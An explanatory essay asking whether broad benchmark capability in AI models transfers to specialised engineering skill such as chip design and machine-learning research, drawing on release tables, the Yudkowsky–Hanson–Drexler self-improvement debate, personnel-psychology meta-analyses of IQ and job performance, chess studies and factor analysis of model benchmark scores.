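# Does broad general capability transfer to specialised engineering skill in AI systems?

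## The question and the background it needs

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, and a model that scores well on one tends to score well on most others. General capability is what those scores have in common, and researchers usually summarise it as one number. Specialised skill is competence at the tasks of a single profession, such as designing a circuit or speeding up a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Whether general capability brings specialised skill matters most for chip design and machine-learning research. AI systems run on chips and learn through training methods, so a model good at either kind of work could help to build better AI.

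OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The results table in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows the model ahead of its listed rivals on several coding tests and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, where it scored 96.0%. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with 87.8% for the best rival. That test consists of 50 problems that take most mathematicians several weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, Astra's 57.2% was the lowest of the four scores in the table.

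The table has no row for chip design. OpenAI does show the model working on electrical engineering, but a demonstration that the developer picked is no substitute for a score. Anyone who wants to know whether the model can design a chip has to infer it from the science and mathematics rows. That inference often assumes transfer, which is when learning or training in one ability improves another.

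### Three claims about scores

People who say that good models are good at everything may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

They may mean that scores correlate across models, so that at a given moment the models that do well on one test mostly do well on another. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models on eight indices, including law, healthcare, finance and engineering. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on all eight.

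A correlation measures that pattern with a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the two sets of scores rise in perfect step, so a model's score on one test can be calculated from its score on the other. Around 0, one score is little help in guessing the other, and below 0, models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a model of November 2026, gives scores for five models from three companies. Across those five, two of the coding tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2, correlate at 0.90. FrontierCode and OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer through its screen, correlate at only 0.52, partly because GPT-6 Astra came third on FrontierCode and last on OSWorld, while Fable 5.1 came last on FrontierCode and third on OSWorld. These figures only illustrate the method, since five models are far too few to settle anything.

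The correlation above compares rival models, but scores also rise together across successive models. Fable 5.2 beat its predecessor on every test in Anthropic's table that both took: 49.1% against 32.4% on FrontierCode, 74.2% against 65.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, and 64.9% against 27.6% on a robotics simulation. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and The Decoder later reported 88% for Fable 5. A shared upward trend will produce a correlation between almost any two tests if the comparison mixes old and new models, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both increase with age.

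Neither pattern establishes that gaining one ability causes a gain in another. A researcher could test this by giving one of two identical copies of a model extra training in mathematics, then setting both the same circuit-design problems. If the copy with extra training designs better circuits, the training transferred. Release tables don't include this comparison. A new model usually differs from the old one in its data, its training methods and the subjects its developer chose to work on. OpenAI, for example, attributes part of Astra's progress in office work to "targeted training for professional environments", so better mathematics may not have contributed to that gain. Correlated scores could come from one shared ability, or from developers working on each field separately.

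A correlation between general capability and engineering skill is enough for a company that only wants to pick the model most likely to do well on a chip project. Someone who wants to know whether more mathematics training will eventually produce a model that can design chips needs evidence that the one improves the other, which is much harder to establish.

### How engineers design a chip

A chip project starts with a specification, a document that sets out what the chip must do, how fast, and within what limits on power and cost. Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit computes and stores on each tick of its clock. For example, a few lines of RTL can describe a counter that adds one to a stored number on every tick. The lines of RTL describe pieces of hardware that all work at the same time, whereas a processor carries out the instructions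 in an ordinary program in order. Beginners can miss this difference because RTL looks like ordinary programming.

Verification, the search for mistakes in the RTL, runs alongside the writing and continues after it. Engineers can't test every possible input. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all. So engineers simulate chosen cases and random ones, and for some properties they use software that proves mathematically that no input can violate them. A missed mistake costs far more than it would in software, because engineers can't patch a chip's wiring after it is manufactured.

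Synthesis turns the RTL into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Placement gives every gate a position on the silicon, and routing draws the metal wires. Software does most of this under engineers' guidance, but the choices are hard because long wires are slow and space is limited. A signal has to get through the slowest chain of gates and wires before the next tick. At a billion ticks a second, it has one nanosecond to do so. If the slowest path needs 1.25 nanoseconds, the engineers must either run the chip at 800 million ticks a second or change the design. The finished layout then goes to a factory, which takes months to make the chip.

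Engineers judge a design by PPA: power, performance and area. Performance is mostly speed, and smaller chips are cheaper because more of them fit on one silicon wafer. Improving one of the three tends to worsen another. A circuit's switching power is roughly αCV²f, where α is the share of the circuit that switches on each clock tick, C its electrical capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. A higher voltage lets the gates switch faster, but raising voltage and frequency by 10% each raises the switching power by about a third. A design can therefore pass every functional test and still be a bad chip. A model that writes correct RTL has done one stage of the job, and its score on that stage does not measure the PPA of the result.

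### How researchers improve machine learning

Machine-learning research has looser stages. A researcher has an idea, say that a different rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers will make it learn faster, then turns the idea into code, runs an experiment and interprets the result. Much of the difficulty is in interpreting the result. Two training runs with the same code but different random starting points end with different scores, so a small gain may be luck. A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. A program can score an experiment instantly but can't judge as quickly whether it was worth running.

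In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) listed parts of this work that software had already taken over. Programs searched for good training settings, better learning rules and better network designs. A person still had to define the space each program searched, and Drexler expected that to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

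Chip design and machine-learning research are both self-improvement tasks, meaning work whose product makes AI systems better or cheaper. Better chips give more computation for the same money, and better training methods get more out of the same computation. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) counts an AI as improving itself whether it rewrites its own code or builds a better chip factory. He adds that extra hardware is worth more with good algorithms, and vice versa.

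The two routes differ in speed, which Yudkowsky thinks is decisive. An investment that returns 1.001-fold every hour is far better than one that returns 100-fold in a year, provided that the gains can be reinvested immediately. Compounded over the 8,760 hours in a year, the hourly investment returns about 6,300-fold. A better training method can be used in the next training run, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured.

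If general capability does transfer to engineering, the consequences could be large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) opens with the claim that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic form of the argument in 1965, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and pointed out that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities". It would therefore design better machines, which would design still better ones. Good's machine could do engineering by definition. Real models have been tested on only some activities, so we need evidence on whether their general ability extends to engineering.

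### The argument from evolution

In his report, Yudkowsky argues from human history that general ability can produce engineering skill. Natural selection shaped human brains for making bows and arrows, spotting predators and outwitting other people. Circuit design gave our ancestors no reproductive advantage, yet people with those brains program computers and design processors. Their engineering skill must therefore be a by-product of some more general ability, and a machine with enough of that ability should gain engineering skill too.

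Yudkowsky writes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. He usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to find good solutions in many different fields without wasting effort. One of his examples of such a solution is a circuit diagram for a faster processor.

This is a good argument that general ability can extend to engineering, but a much weaker guide to how far it extends. Yudkowsky himself stresses how badly human brains suit some of the work people now give them. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, could compete with the computer Deep Blue for a time, so much of his general mental ability must have been useful in chess, but later programs far surpassed him using ordinary amounts of computing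 power. Human brains do well at chess and very badly at mental arithmetic, and we cannot tell from evolution where chip design falls between them. The argument also rests on a single species, as Yudkowsky admits.

Today's models also differ from early humans in that developers deliberately train them on a great deal of programming. This weakens the analogy, because a model's skill at code is not a by-product in the way a human programmer's is.

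The obvious reply to the evolutionary argument is that designing chips takes more than a brain. An engineer also needs school, university and years of practice, all of which depend on a written record built up over many generations. People who lived fifty thousand years ago had much the same brains but did not design circuits. Yudkowsky takes the core of this reply seriously. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and far better at passing on what they learn, and any part of the achievement that is due to writing cannot also be credited to better brains. Perhaps the large gain came only once, when a species began to accumulate knowledge, and extra brainpower after that adds much less.

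Yudkowsky answers that culture and brainpower depend on each other. If chimpanzees could pass skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Access to culture is not enough for humans either, since many people have tried to learn linear algebra and failed. This answer does not fully refute the reply, because an input can be indispensable and still bring small returns when someone adds more of it. Yudkowsky considers several further objections and counter-objections, and he treats the case for a one-time gain from communication as much stronger than the case for a final threshold of generality that humans have already crossed.

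The argument supports only the more modest conclusion that general ability makes an engineering skill possible, and probably quicker, to acquire. The skill still takes instruction and practice in the field. An AI model gets much of that instruction from the text it trained on. There is less such text for circuits than for ordinary software, because chip companies keep most of their designs private.

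### Hanson's tools and Drexler's services

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AI's ability to improve itself in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. Hanson, an economist, stressed the gradual accumulation of many specific tools and skills. In his view, a system is capable because it contains many good parts, most of which others made, much as a rich country owes its wealth to many inventions from elsewhere. Yudkowsky later summarised Hanson's view as the claim that no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and that human-level AI would not change this. Hanson had not confirmed that this summary was fair. Gradual progress in this sense can still be fast, and Hanson has predicted a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.

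Drexler argues that a general learner is not already a general expert. Even an ideal learning algorithm, he writes, would "enable but not entail" any particular competence, because time, information and computing resources are always limited. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, and one of these services would develop new ones. He summarises the idea in a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019): "Automated service development is general intelligence". On this view, the development system as a whole would be general, and no single model would need every skill.

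Drexler argues that AI research can be automated incrementally. He assumes that advances in AI let it take over human tasks bit by bit. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so AI can take those over bit by bit too. The argument doesn't require a single system that can do all of them. Drexler's specialised systems can also have broad knowledge. A translation service would translate better if it had a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, but it would still only translate.

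Events since 2019 count against part of this picture. One model now leads the rankings in law, healthcare and coding, whereas a reader of Drexler might have expected a separate product for each. Another part has held up better. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, helper models that each work on a piece of a job. This looks much like a service that calls on other services, although the subagents are typically general-purpose models themselves.

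### What the three positions imply for test results

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Drexler could all accept that scores correlate and rise together, since a developer that improves every field at once will produce both patterns however the improvement comes about. They disagree about fields where nobody has made a special effort. None of the three was forecasting benchmark scores, so what follows applies their arguments rather than reporting predictions they made.

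If Yudkowsky is right, a model with more general capability should design better circuits even if its developer made no specific effort to improve that skill, at least once it has the manuals and the tools. Systems with extra training in the field should lose their advantage as general models improve. A large jump in general capability that left engineering scores flat would be evidence against his view. A narrow program that excels at engineering would be consistent with it, because he allowed that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might be disproportionately good at programming.

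That flat line is unsurprising on Hanson's view. If he is right, chip-design scores should depend on the circuit data, software tools and practice put into the field, and a model's overall score should add little to a forecast that already accounts for those. Drexler's argument leads to much the same expectation about field-specific work. It also implies that progress will come task by task, so a system might be excellent at searching through possible layouts but poor at deciding what the chip is for.

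A useful comparison is between a new general-purpose model and an older one that has had domain adaptation, which is further training on the data or tasks of one field. If the new model designs better circuits without any such training, that is some evidence against Hanson and Drexler's view. If the older model's circuits are better, the general score was a poor guide to skill at circuit design. Outsiders can rarely be sure that the new model wasn't trained on circuits, because developers seldom publish what their models trained on.

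## How well general intelligence predicts skilled performance in people

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether general ability carries over to specialised skill in people. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as finding the next shape in a pattern. Psychologists call what those scores have in common general cognitive ability, or g, and an IQ score is an estimate of it. If g were enough for any job, employers could choose engineers by IQ test alone.

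Researchers check how true that is by giving people an ability test, measuring how well each of them works (usually by a supervisor's rating) and calculating the correlation between the two. Personnel psychologists call this correlation the test's validity.

### From 0.51 to 0.22

For two decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published it in 1998 in a summary of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three co-authors reanalysed the evidence and lowered the estimate to 0.31. They explain the change in a follow-up article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. General ability had been the main focus of Schmidt and Hunter's summary, but it came fifth in the revised ranking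 of predictors, behind structured interviews, job-knowledge tests, questionnaires about a person's background and samples of the work itself.

Both estimates use twentieth-century data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total, and finds a correlation of 0.22.

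All three correlations are estimates that researchers reached by adjusting raw correlations upwards, to allow for two things that make the relationship look weaker than it is. The average raw correlation in the recent samples was 0.16.

One problem is that supervisors' ratings are unreliable. Two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at only about 0.6, and this noise weakens every correlation that involves the ratings. Researchers correct for it by dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability (0.6), which raises 0.16 to about 0.21. Both sides of the debate accept this correction.

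The other is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when researchers compare only a narrow band of people. Employers want to know how well a test predicts performance among everyone who applies, but they can only observe the performance of the people they hire. If they hire mostly high scorers, the differences in ability among their staff are small, and other influences on performance swamp them. When an employer selects people on the test itself, the correlation among those it hires is

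r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of test scores among the people hired divided by the standard deviation among applicants. If r is 0.5 and hiring halves the standard deviation, so that u is also 0.5, then r′ is 0.25 divided by √0.8125, or 0.28. A researcher who looked only at employees would find a correlation little more than half as large as the one among all applicants.

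Researchers can run the calculation backwards, from the correlation among employees to the one among applicants. This requires a reliable value of u, and most of the dispute is about where that value should come from. It also requires the right formula. Sackett and colleagues point out that this one strictly applies only when an employer hires on the test alone, which they call "exceedingly rare". Other formulas cover the more common cases.

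### The dispute over range restriction

Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 includes a large correction for range restriction, and Sackett's 0.31 includes none.

Sackett and colleagues leave out the correction because of how researchers collect their data. In about 80% of studies, researchers test people who already have the job. In others, they test applicants and later measure the performance of those who were hired. Only these applicant studies record the applicants' scores, so only they can supply a value of u. Earlier meta-analyses took u from them and applied it to all the other studies. Sackett and colleagues argue that this overcorrects, because the employers in those other studies had not used the test to hire anyone.

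If an employer hires the top half of its applicants as ranked by the ability test, the spread of test scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants. If it instead ranks them by an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the figure is 92%, and correcting for the reduced spread hardly matters. Sackett and colleagues treat 0.5 as roughly the highest correlation to expect between two different kinds of selection method.

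Three sets of critics replied in the same journal. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Sackett and his colleagues relied on reasoning to judge how much range restriction to expect when they could have checked the data. Most of the older evidence comes from one American government test, the General Aptitude Test Battery, and its manual reports the spread of scores in every sample. Hunter compared those spreads with the spread across the working population and found an average ratio (u) of 0.67. The range also narrows for reasons unrelated to a hiring test. Employers dismiss weak staff and promote strong ones out of the job, and some of the best candidates turn down offers.

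Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, put the usual u for ability tests at about 0.70, and add that a lack of information about range restriction is not evidence that there is none. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select for ability even when they don't use ability tests, because they ask for degrees and hold interviews, and clever people tend to do well at both. People also drift towards jobs that suit their abilities.

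Sackett's answer to the figure of 0.67 is the strongest part of his side's case. Sackett, Berry and colleagues explain in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he pooled the workers from every job and treated the pool as the applicants for each one. But the people who apply for one job are more alike than the workforce as a whole, by about 10% in Sackett's earlier measurements. In 2019, Salgado and Moscoso went back to hundreds of the reports behind Hunter's figure and got 0.77, which becomes 0.86 after the 10% adjustment. A newer batch of studies with the same test, covering about 38,000 people, shows even less narrowing.

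The figure of 0.67 also seems implausible for studies of existing staff. An employer that hired only the top tenth of its applicants would need a hiring method that correlated at about 0.8 with the ability test to narrow the spread of scores that much.

Oh and his co-authors cited a 1984 meta-analysis as evidence that correlations are about the same in studies of current staff and studies of applicants. Sackett and colleagues point out that they quoted only half of a sentence from it. The meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.34 in studies of current staff, 0.30 in studies of applicants where the employer had not used the test to choose whom to hire, and 0.26 where the employer had. Range restriction should produce this drop in the last group.

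The choice of u explains only part of the gap between the estimates. Applying the formula above in reverse to 0.31 gives about 0.35 with Sackett's u of 0.86 and about 0.44 with Hunter's 0.67, both below 0.51.

Sackett has the stronger argument about how well a test predicts performance among applicants for one job. Kulikowski's point still applies to the separate question of whether general ability matters for engineering. An answer to that question should take into account people who never applied because they failed mathematics at school, and no study of engineers or of applicants for engineering jobs includes them.

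More recent evidence suggests that this filtering has become stronger. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability validity coefficients*, compared 649 correlations from four periods. Ability accounted for 42.3% of the differences in performance in the historical corrected figures, but only 2.6% in the contemporary ones. They attribute the drop to applicants for a given job becoming more alike in ability, as more people go to university and employers use degrees as a rough substitute for a test. If they are right, a low correlation among today's job applicants is partly the result of education having already sorted them by ability.

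### Harder jobs and better measures of performance

The critics' other main objection is that the estimates cover different jobs. According to Ones and Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 applied to jobs of medium complexity, whereas Sackett's 0.31 covers jobs of all kinds. Kulikowski argues that the two figures aren't comparable, since ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs. Salgado and Moscoso also found that validity depends on job complexity.

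Sackett and colleagues do not address this point in their reply, but they do respond to a related argument, that ability should matter more now because jobs demand more thought. They say jobs also demand more teamwork than they used to, and supervisors take that into account in their ratings. If ability does little for teamwork, it will predict less of the overall rating even as technical work gets harder. This is a reasonable explanation for a falling average, but it gives no reason to expect a low figure for the technical side of a complex job. Chip design is among the most complex jobs, so 0.22 is probably too low for it.

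A supervisor's rating is also a poor measure of technical skill. In Project A, a large US Army research programme in the 1980s, trained observers watched soldiers carry out set tasks, such as repairing a broken radio, and ticked off each step done correctly. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, report that general ability correlated at 0.65 with soldiers' general soldiering proficiency but at only 0.15 with the ratings they received from supervisors and peers. Both figures are corrected for range restriction, which is more defensible here than in most studies because the army had used an ability test to select its recruits.

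Some of that difference comes from effort. Soldiers under observation for a few minutes do their best, whereas a supervisor's rating reflects months of ordinary work. Ability is a better predictor of what people can do than of what they usually do. An AI benchmark is much more like the radio test than the supervisor's rating, so the higher figure is the better human comparison for benchmark scores.

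Sackett and colleagues also describe general ability as a very strong predictor of how well people learn, both in higher education and in job training, and as the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training. They add that nobody had yet rechecked those correlations for the overcorrection they found elsewhere. The finding fits the modest conclusion of the argument from evolution, that general ability makes an engineering skill quicker to acquire.

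The dispute is not over. Six of the critics joined forces in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

### What the estimates mean for one worker

Correlations are hard to picture, so consider a worker who is two standard deviations above average in ability, in the top 2 or 3% of people. If the correlation between ability and performance is r, this worker's expected performance is 2r standard deviations above average, and actual performance varies around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Assuming bell-shaped distributions, the chance that this worker outperforms the average worker is the share of a standard bell curve below 2r/√(1 − r²).

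| Estimate | Correlation | Differences in performance that ability accounts for | Chance of outperforming the average worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 26% | 88% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 10% | 74% |
| *A Contemporary Look*, 2023 | 0.22 | 5% | 67% |

The percentages in the third column are the squares of the correlations, and they make the relationship look weaker than it is. A correlation that accounts for only 5% of the differences still gives the very able worker a two-in-three chance. An employer who hires hundreds of people will gain a good deal from those odds, but a one-in-three chance of being wrong is high when judging a single worker.

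Averages also don't show how much the relationship varies between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate from the older data that the true correlation is below 0.13 in about a tenth of settings. The range is wide enough that the correlation could be high in complex jobs and low in simple ones.

Sackett and his co-authors estimate that an ability test adds less to other information about a candidate than older estimates implied. They combined the test with five other measures, including structured interviews and questionnaires about a person's background. All six together correlate with job performance at 0.61, and the other five alone correlate at 0.56. On the older estimates, leaving out the ability test lowered the correlation from 0.66 to 0.46. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that the measures at the top of the revised ranking, such as job-knowledge tests, themselves reflect ability, because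 abler people learn the job faster. If they are right, a prediction made without the ability test still reflects ability.

### Chess players

Most workers are not experts, and K. Anders Ericsson, the psychologist best known for studying expertise, argued that general ability stops mattering for those who are. He thought it helps beginners, but that long practice builds specialised mental mechanisms that experts rely on instead. He and two co-authors wrote in 2007 that IQ did not correlate with expert performance in fields such as chess, music and medicine.

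Chess is a good test because Elo ratings are based on tournament results rather than a supervisor's opinion. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Reasoning, knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed each correlated with chess skill at between 0.22 and 0.25, with an average of 0.24. Ericsson was therefore wrong to deny any link, at least for players in general.

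Ericsson's weaker claim fared better. Reasoning ability correlated with skill at 0.32 among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones, which looks like what he predicted, though there are other possible explanations. The ranked players' ratings had a standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole. That narrower spread alone would reduce a correlation of 0.32 to about 0.24, which accounts for less than half of the drop. Age may explain some of the rest, since all the adults were ranked and most of the children were not. The measures of skill also differed between the two groups. Ranked players had tournament ratings, whereas nearly all the unranked ones had taken a test of chess problems, which may resemble an IQ test more than a tournament does.

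Burgoyne and colleagues, however, cite studies of ordinary jobs in which ability predicted performance just as well among experienced workers as among new ones. They suggest that whether ability becomes less predictive with experience may depend on the task. A chess player repeatedly sees familiar patterns and can learn how to respond to them, but a musician sight-reading an unfamiliar score cannot prepare in the same way. Chip design involves both kinds of task, since engineers reuse standard blocks but also meet faults that nobody has seen before.

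Another objection is that experts may score well on intelligence tests only because universities require high scores for admission. Chess offers a way to test this, because people can join a chess club without passing an exam. *Checking the "Academic Selection" argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) compared chess players with non-players in seven studies of 485 people, most of which matched the two groups for age and education. The players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on tests related to intelligence (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.72). At that gap, a randomly chosen player would outscore a randomly chosen non-player about 64% of the time.

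So entrance exams can't be the whole explanation. The comparison still doesn't show that ability made these people good at chess, because clever people may like the game more. Players are also an already able group. In the five studies that measured full IQ, they averaged about 120, against 100 for the general population. This makes ability look less important in studies that compare players only with one another.

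### Practice and narrower abilities

Practice is the obvious candidate to explain any part of expert skill that general ability does not. In *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled studies of deliberate practice, meaning structured activity people undertake to improve. Such practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions.

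The 26% figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.51. Schmidt and Hunter's supporters regarded the same correlation as strong evidence for the importance of general ability, yet many readers took these numbers as evidence against the importance of practice. In games, practice predicts skill far better than ability does. The tiny figure for professions is harder to believe, since no one becomes a surgeon or a chip designer without years of training. Everyone in a profession has had that training, so range restriction lowers the correlation here too. Hours of practice and quality of work are also much harder to measure in an office than in chess.

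Engineers may depend on particular abilities as well as general ability. *Spatial Ability for STEM Domains* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2009) used data on about 400,000 American high-school students, whom researchers tested and then followed up more than a decade later. Of those who later earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 45% had been in the top 4% for spatial ability, the skill of picturing and rotating shapes in the mind. Spatial ability overlaps with general ability, so general ability accounts for some of this result. The study also shows who entered and qualified in these fields, but not who did the best work in them.

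Common sense can be wrong about which narrow ability a skill needs. Burgoyne and colleagues found that chess skill correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with visuospatial ability (0.13), even though chess looks like a spatial game. Among ranked players, the visuospatial correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

For a long time personnel psychologists believed that measuring narrow abilities added almost nothing to predictions based on general intelligence (g). Christopher Nye, Jenny Ma and Serena Wee challenged this in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2022), arguing that earlier studies had mostly tested the narrow abilities that overlap most with g, which could add little to those predictions. When they included abilities that overlap less with g, these improved predictions of how well people performed their tasks and how well they did in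 training.

Software developers are the professionals closest to chip designers who have a good study of their own. Gunnar Bergersen and Jan-Eric Gustafsson tested 65 of them over two days for *Programming Skill, Knowledge, and Working Memory Among Professional Software Developers from an Investment Theory Perspective* (2011). Working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in the mind, is closely related to general ability. Developers with better working memory were better programmers, but the advantage came through their knowledge of programming. They had apparently used their ability to learn more, which made them skilled. The sample is small, as the researchers warn, but the result agrees with what Ones and Viswesvaran say about job knowledge. It also partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky, because ability matters but works through accumulated knowledge of the field.

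### Whether training in one field helps in another

All these correlations compare different people, so they leave open whether a person who improves at one thing will improve at others. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, describes a student who practised repeating strings of random digits for more than 230 hours. The longest string he could manage grew from 7 digits to 79, but when the researchers switched to consonants, he could repeat only about six. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times, which he couldn't do with letters.

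Across people, memory for digits and memory for letters correlate strongly. Improving one of them in this student did nothing for the other.

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, to tasks much like the one a person practised, from far transfer, to tasks that share little with it. Near transfer is common, but there is little good evidence of far transfer. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017). Many studies report that children who take up one of these do better at school or on reasoning tests. The benefit shrinks towards zero when the comparison group also does something new and engaging, which suggests that most of it came from the novelty and attention. Similarly, people who use commercial brain-training programs get better at the games but show little improvement on unrelated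 tasks.

The best evidence on the other side comes from ordinary schooling. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), pooled studies of more than 600,000 people, many of which used changes in the school-leaving age or cut-off dates for starting school. An extra year of education raised IQ scores by roughly one to five points. School is far broader than a memory exercise and lasts far longer, so breadth may explain the difference. Schools also teach some of what IQ tests cover, such as vocabulary and arithmetic, so part of the gain could be near transfer.

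Studies of world-class performers also hint that breadth helps. Arne Güllich, Michael Barth and colleagues reviewed the histories of top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025). The best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people. Outstanding children had usually specialised early and improved fast, while adults who reached world class had more often practised several disciplines when young and improved more slowly at first. Practice in one discipline may have helped them in another. But trying several fields also gives people more chances to find the one that suits them, and specialising later may spare them injury or boredom. A study of people's histories cannot separate these explanations.

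### How AI models differ from people

The numbers above can't be used to forecast AI performance. People share one basic brain design, and the gap between an average person and a brilliant one is small compared with the gap between a small AI model and a large one. Models can differ a hundredfold in size and in the amount of data they learn from. A wider spread of ability strengthens the correlation between ability and performance. By the range-restriction formula, a correlation of 0.22 would rise to 0.56 in a group of workers with three times the normal spread of ability, even if each extra point of ability improved their work by the same amount as before. A high correlation across AI models therefore would not prove that general capability improves their performance more than it improves people's.

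People also have limited time to practise. Someone who spends ten years learning to design circuits can't spend the same ten years on law, so even very able experts stay narrow. A developer can train one model on both subjects at once by adding computing power, and then make any number of copies.

Practice is harder to control for in studies of AI than in studies of people. A psychologist can ask chess players roughly how many hours they have trained and compare those with similar totals. Outsiders can rarely make the same comparison between AI models. The companies with the most computing power can also afford the most circuit-design exercises, so general capability and practice in the field may rise together from one model to the next.

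Finally, researchers can measure people's general ability before specialised training begins. Sala and colleagues cite a long-running study of gifted children who took a university entrance test at age 13, before starting the specialised training their careers required. Their scores predicted how many scientific publications and patents they would produce as adults. An AI model learns to reason and learns about circuits in the same training, often from the same documents, so researchers have no measure of its general ability from before it was trained on circuits.

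## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers measure general ability in AI models by collecting the scores of many finished models on many tests and calculating how much of the variation the tests share. The general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of that shared variation.

### From a table of scores to a factor

The table has a row for each model and a column for each test. Some tests are harder than others, so researchers standardise every column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 is then one standard deviation above the test's average. Next they calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. If all the correlations are positive, the tests form what psychologists call a positive manifold.

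Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, a pattern called a positive manifold, and they averaged 0.73. For example, HellaSwag, in which models choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, correlates at 0.58 with GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. It correlates at 0.61 with a mathematics test covering statistics, algebra and econometrics. GSM8K and the mathematics test correlate at 0.80.

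Principal component analysis first finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance. For these three tests, the best weights are 0.53, 0.59 and 0.60, and the resulting sum has a variance of 2.33. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The first principal component accounts for 2.33/3, or 78%, of that total, and further components account for the rest.

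The share is easy to work out when all k tests correlate at the same value, r. The weights are then equal, so the first component is a multiple of the plain sum of the scores. The variance of that sum is k (1 for each test) plus r for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different tests. Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 divides this by k, which leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. The total variance is k, so

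share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The share of variance explained by the first principal component means little without the number of tests. Twelve tests that all correlate at 0.73 give a share of 9.03/12, or about 75%, but so do two tests that correlate at only 0.5. Even five uncorrelated tests give 20%.

When all the correlations are positive, the first component must also have a positive weight on every test. Only the component's size adds information beyond the fact that the tests correlate.

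Factor analysis makes a stronger assumption, that each score is the general factor multiplied by the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test, such as a special skill or luck. If that is right, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.67 for HellaSwag, 0.87 for GSM8K and 0.92 for the mathematics test reproduce the correlations above (0.87 × 0.92 is 0.80, for example). The factor's share of the variance in each test is the square of its loading, and these shares average 68%. Principal component analysis gave 78% because a component also includes some of each test's remainder. The two methods nearly agree when there are many tests. For twelve tests that all correlate with one another at 0.73, the factor accounts for 73% of the variance and the first component for 75%.

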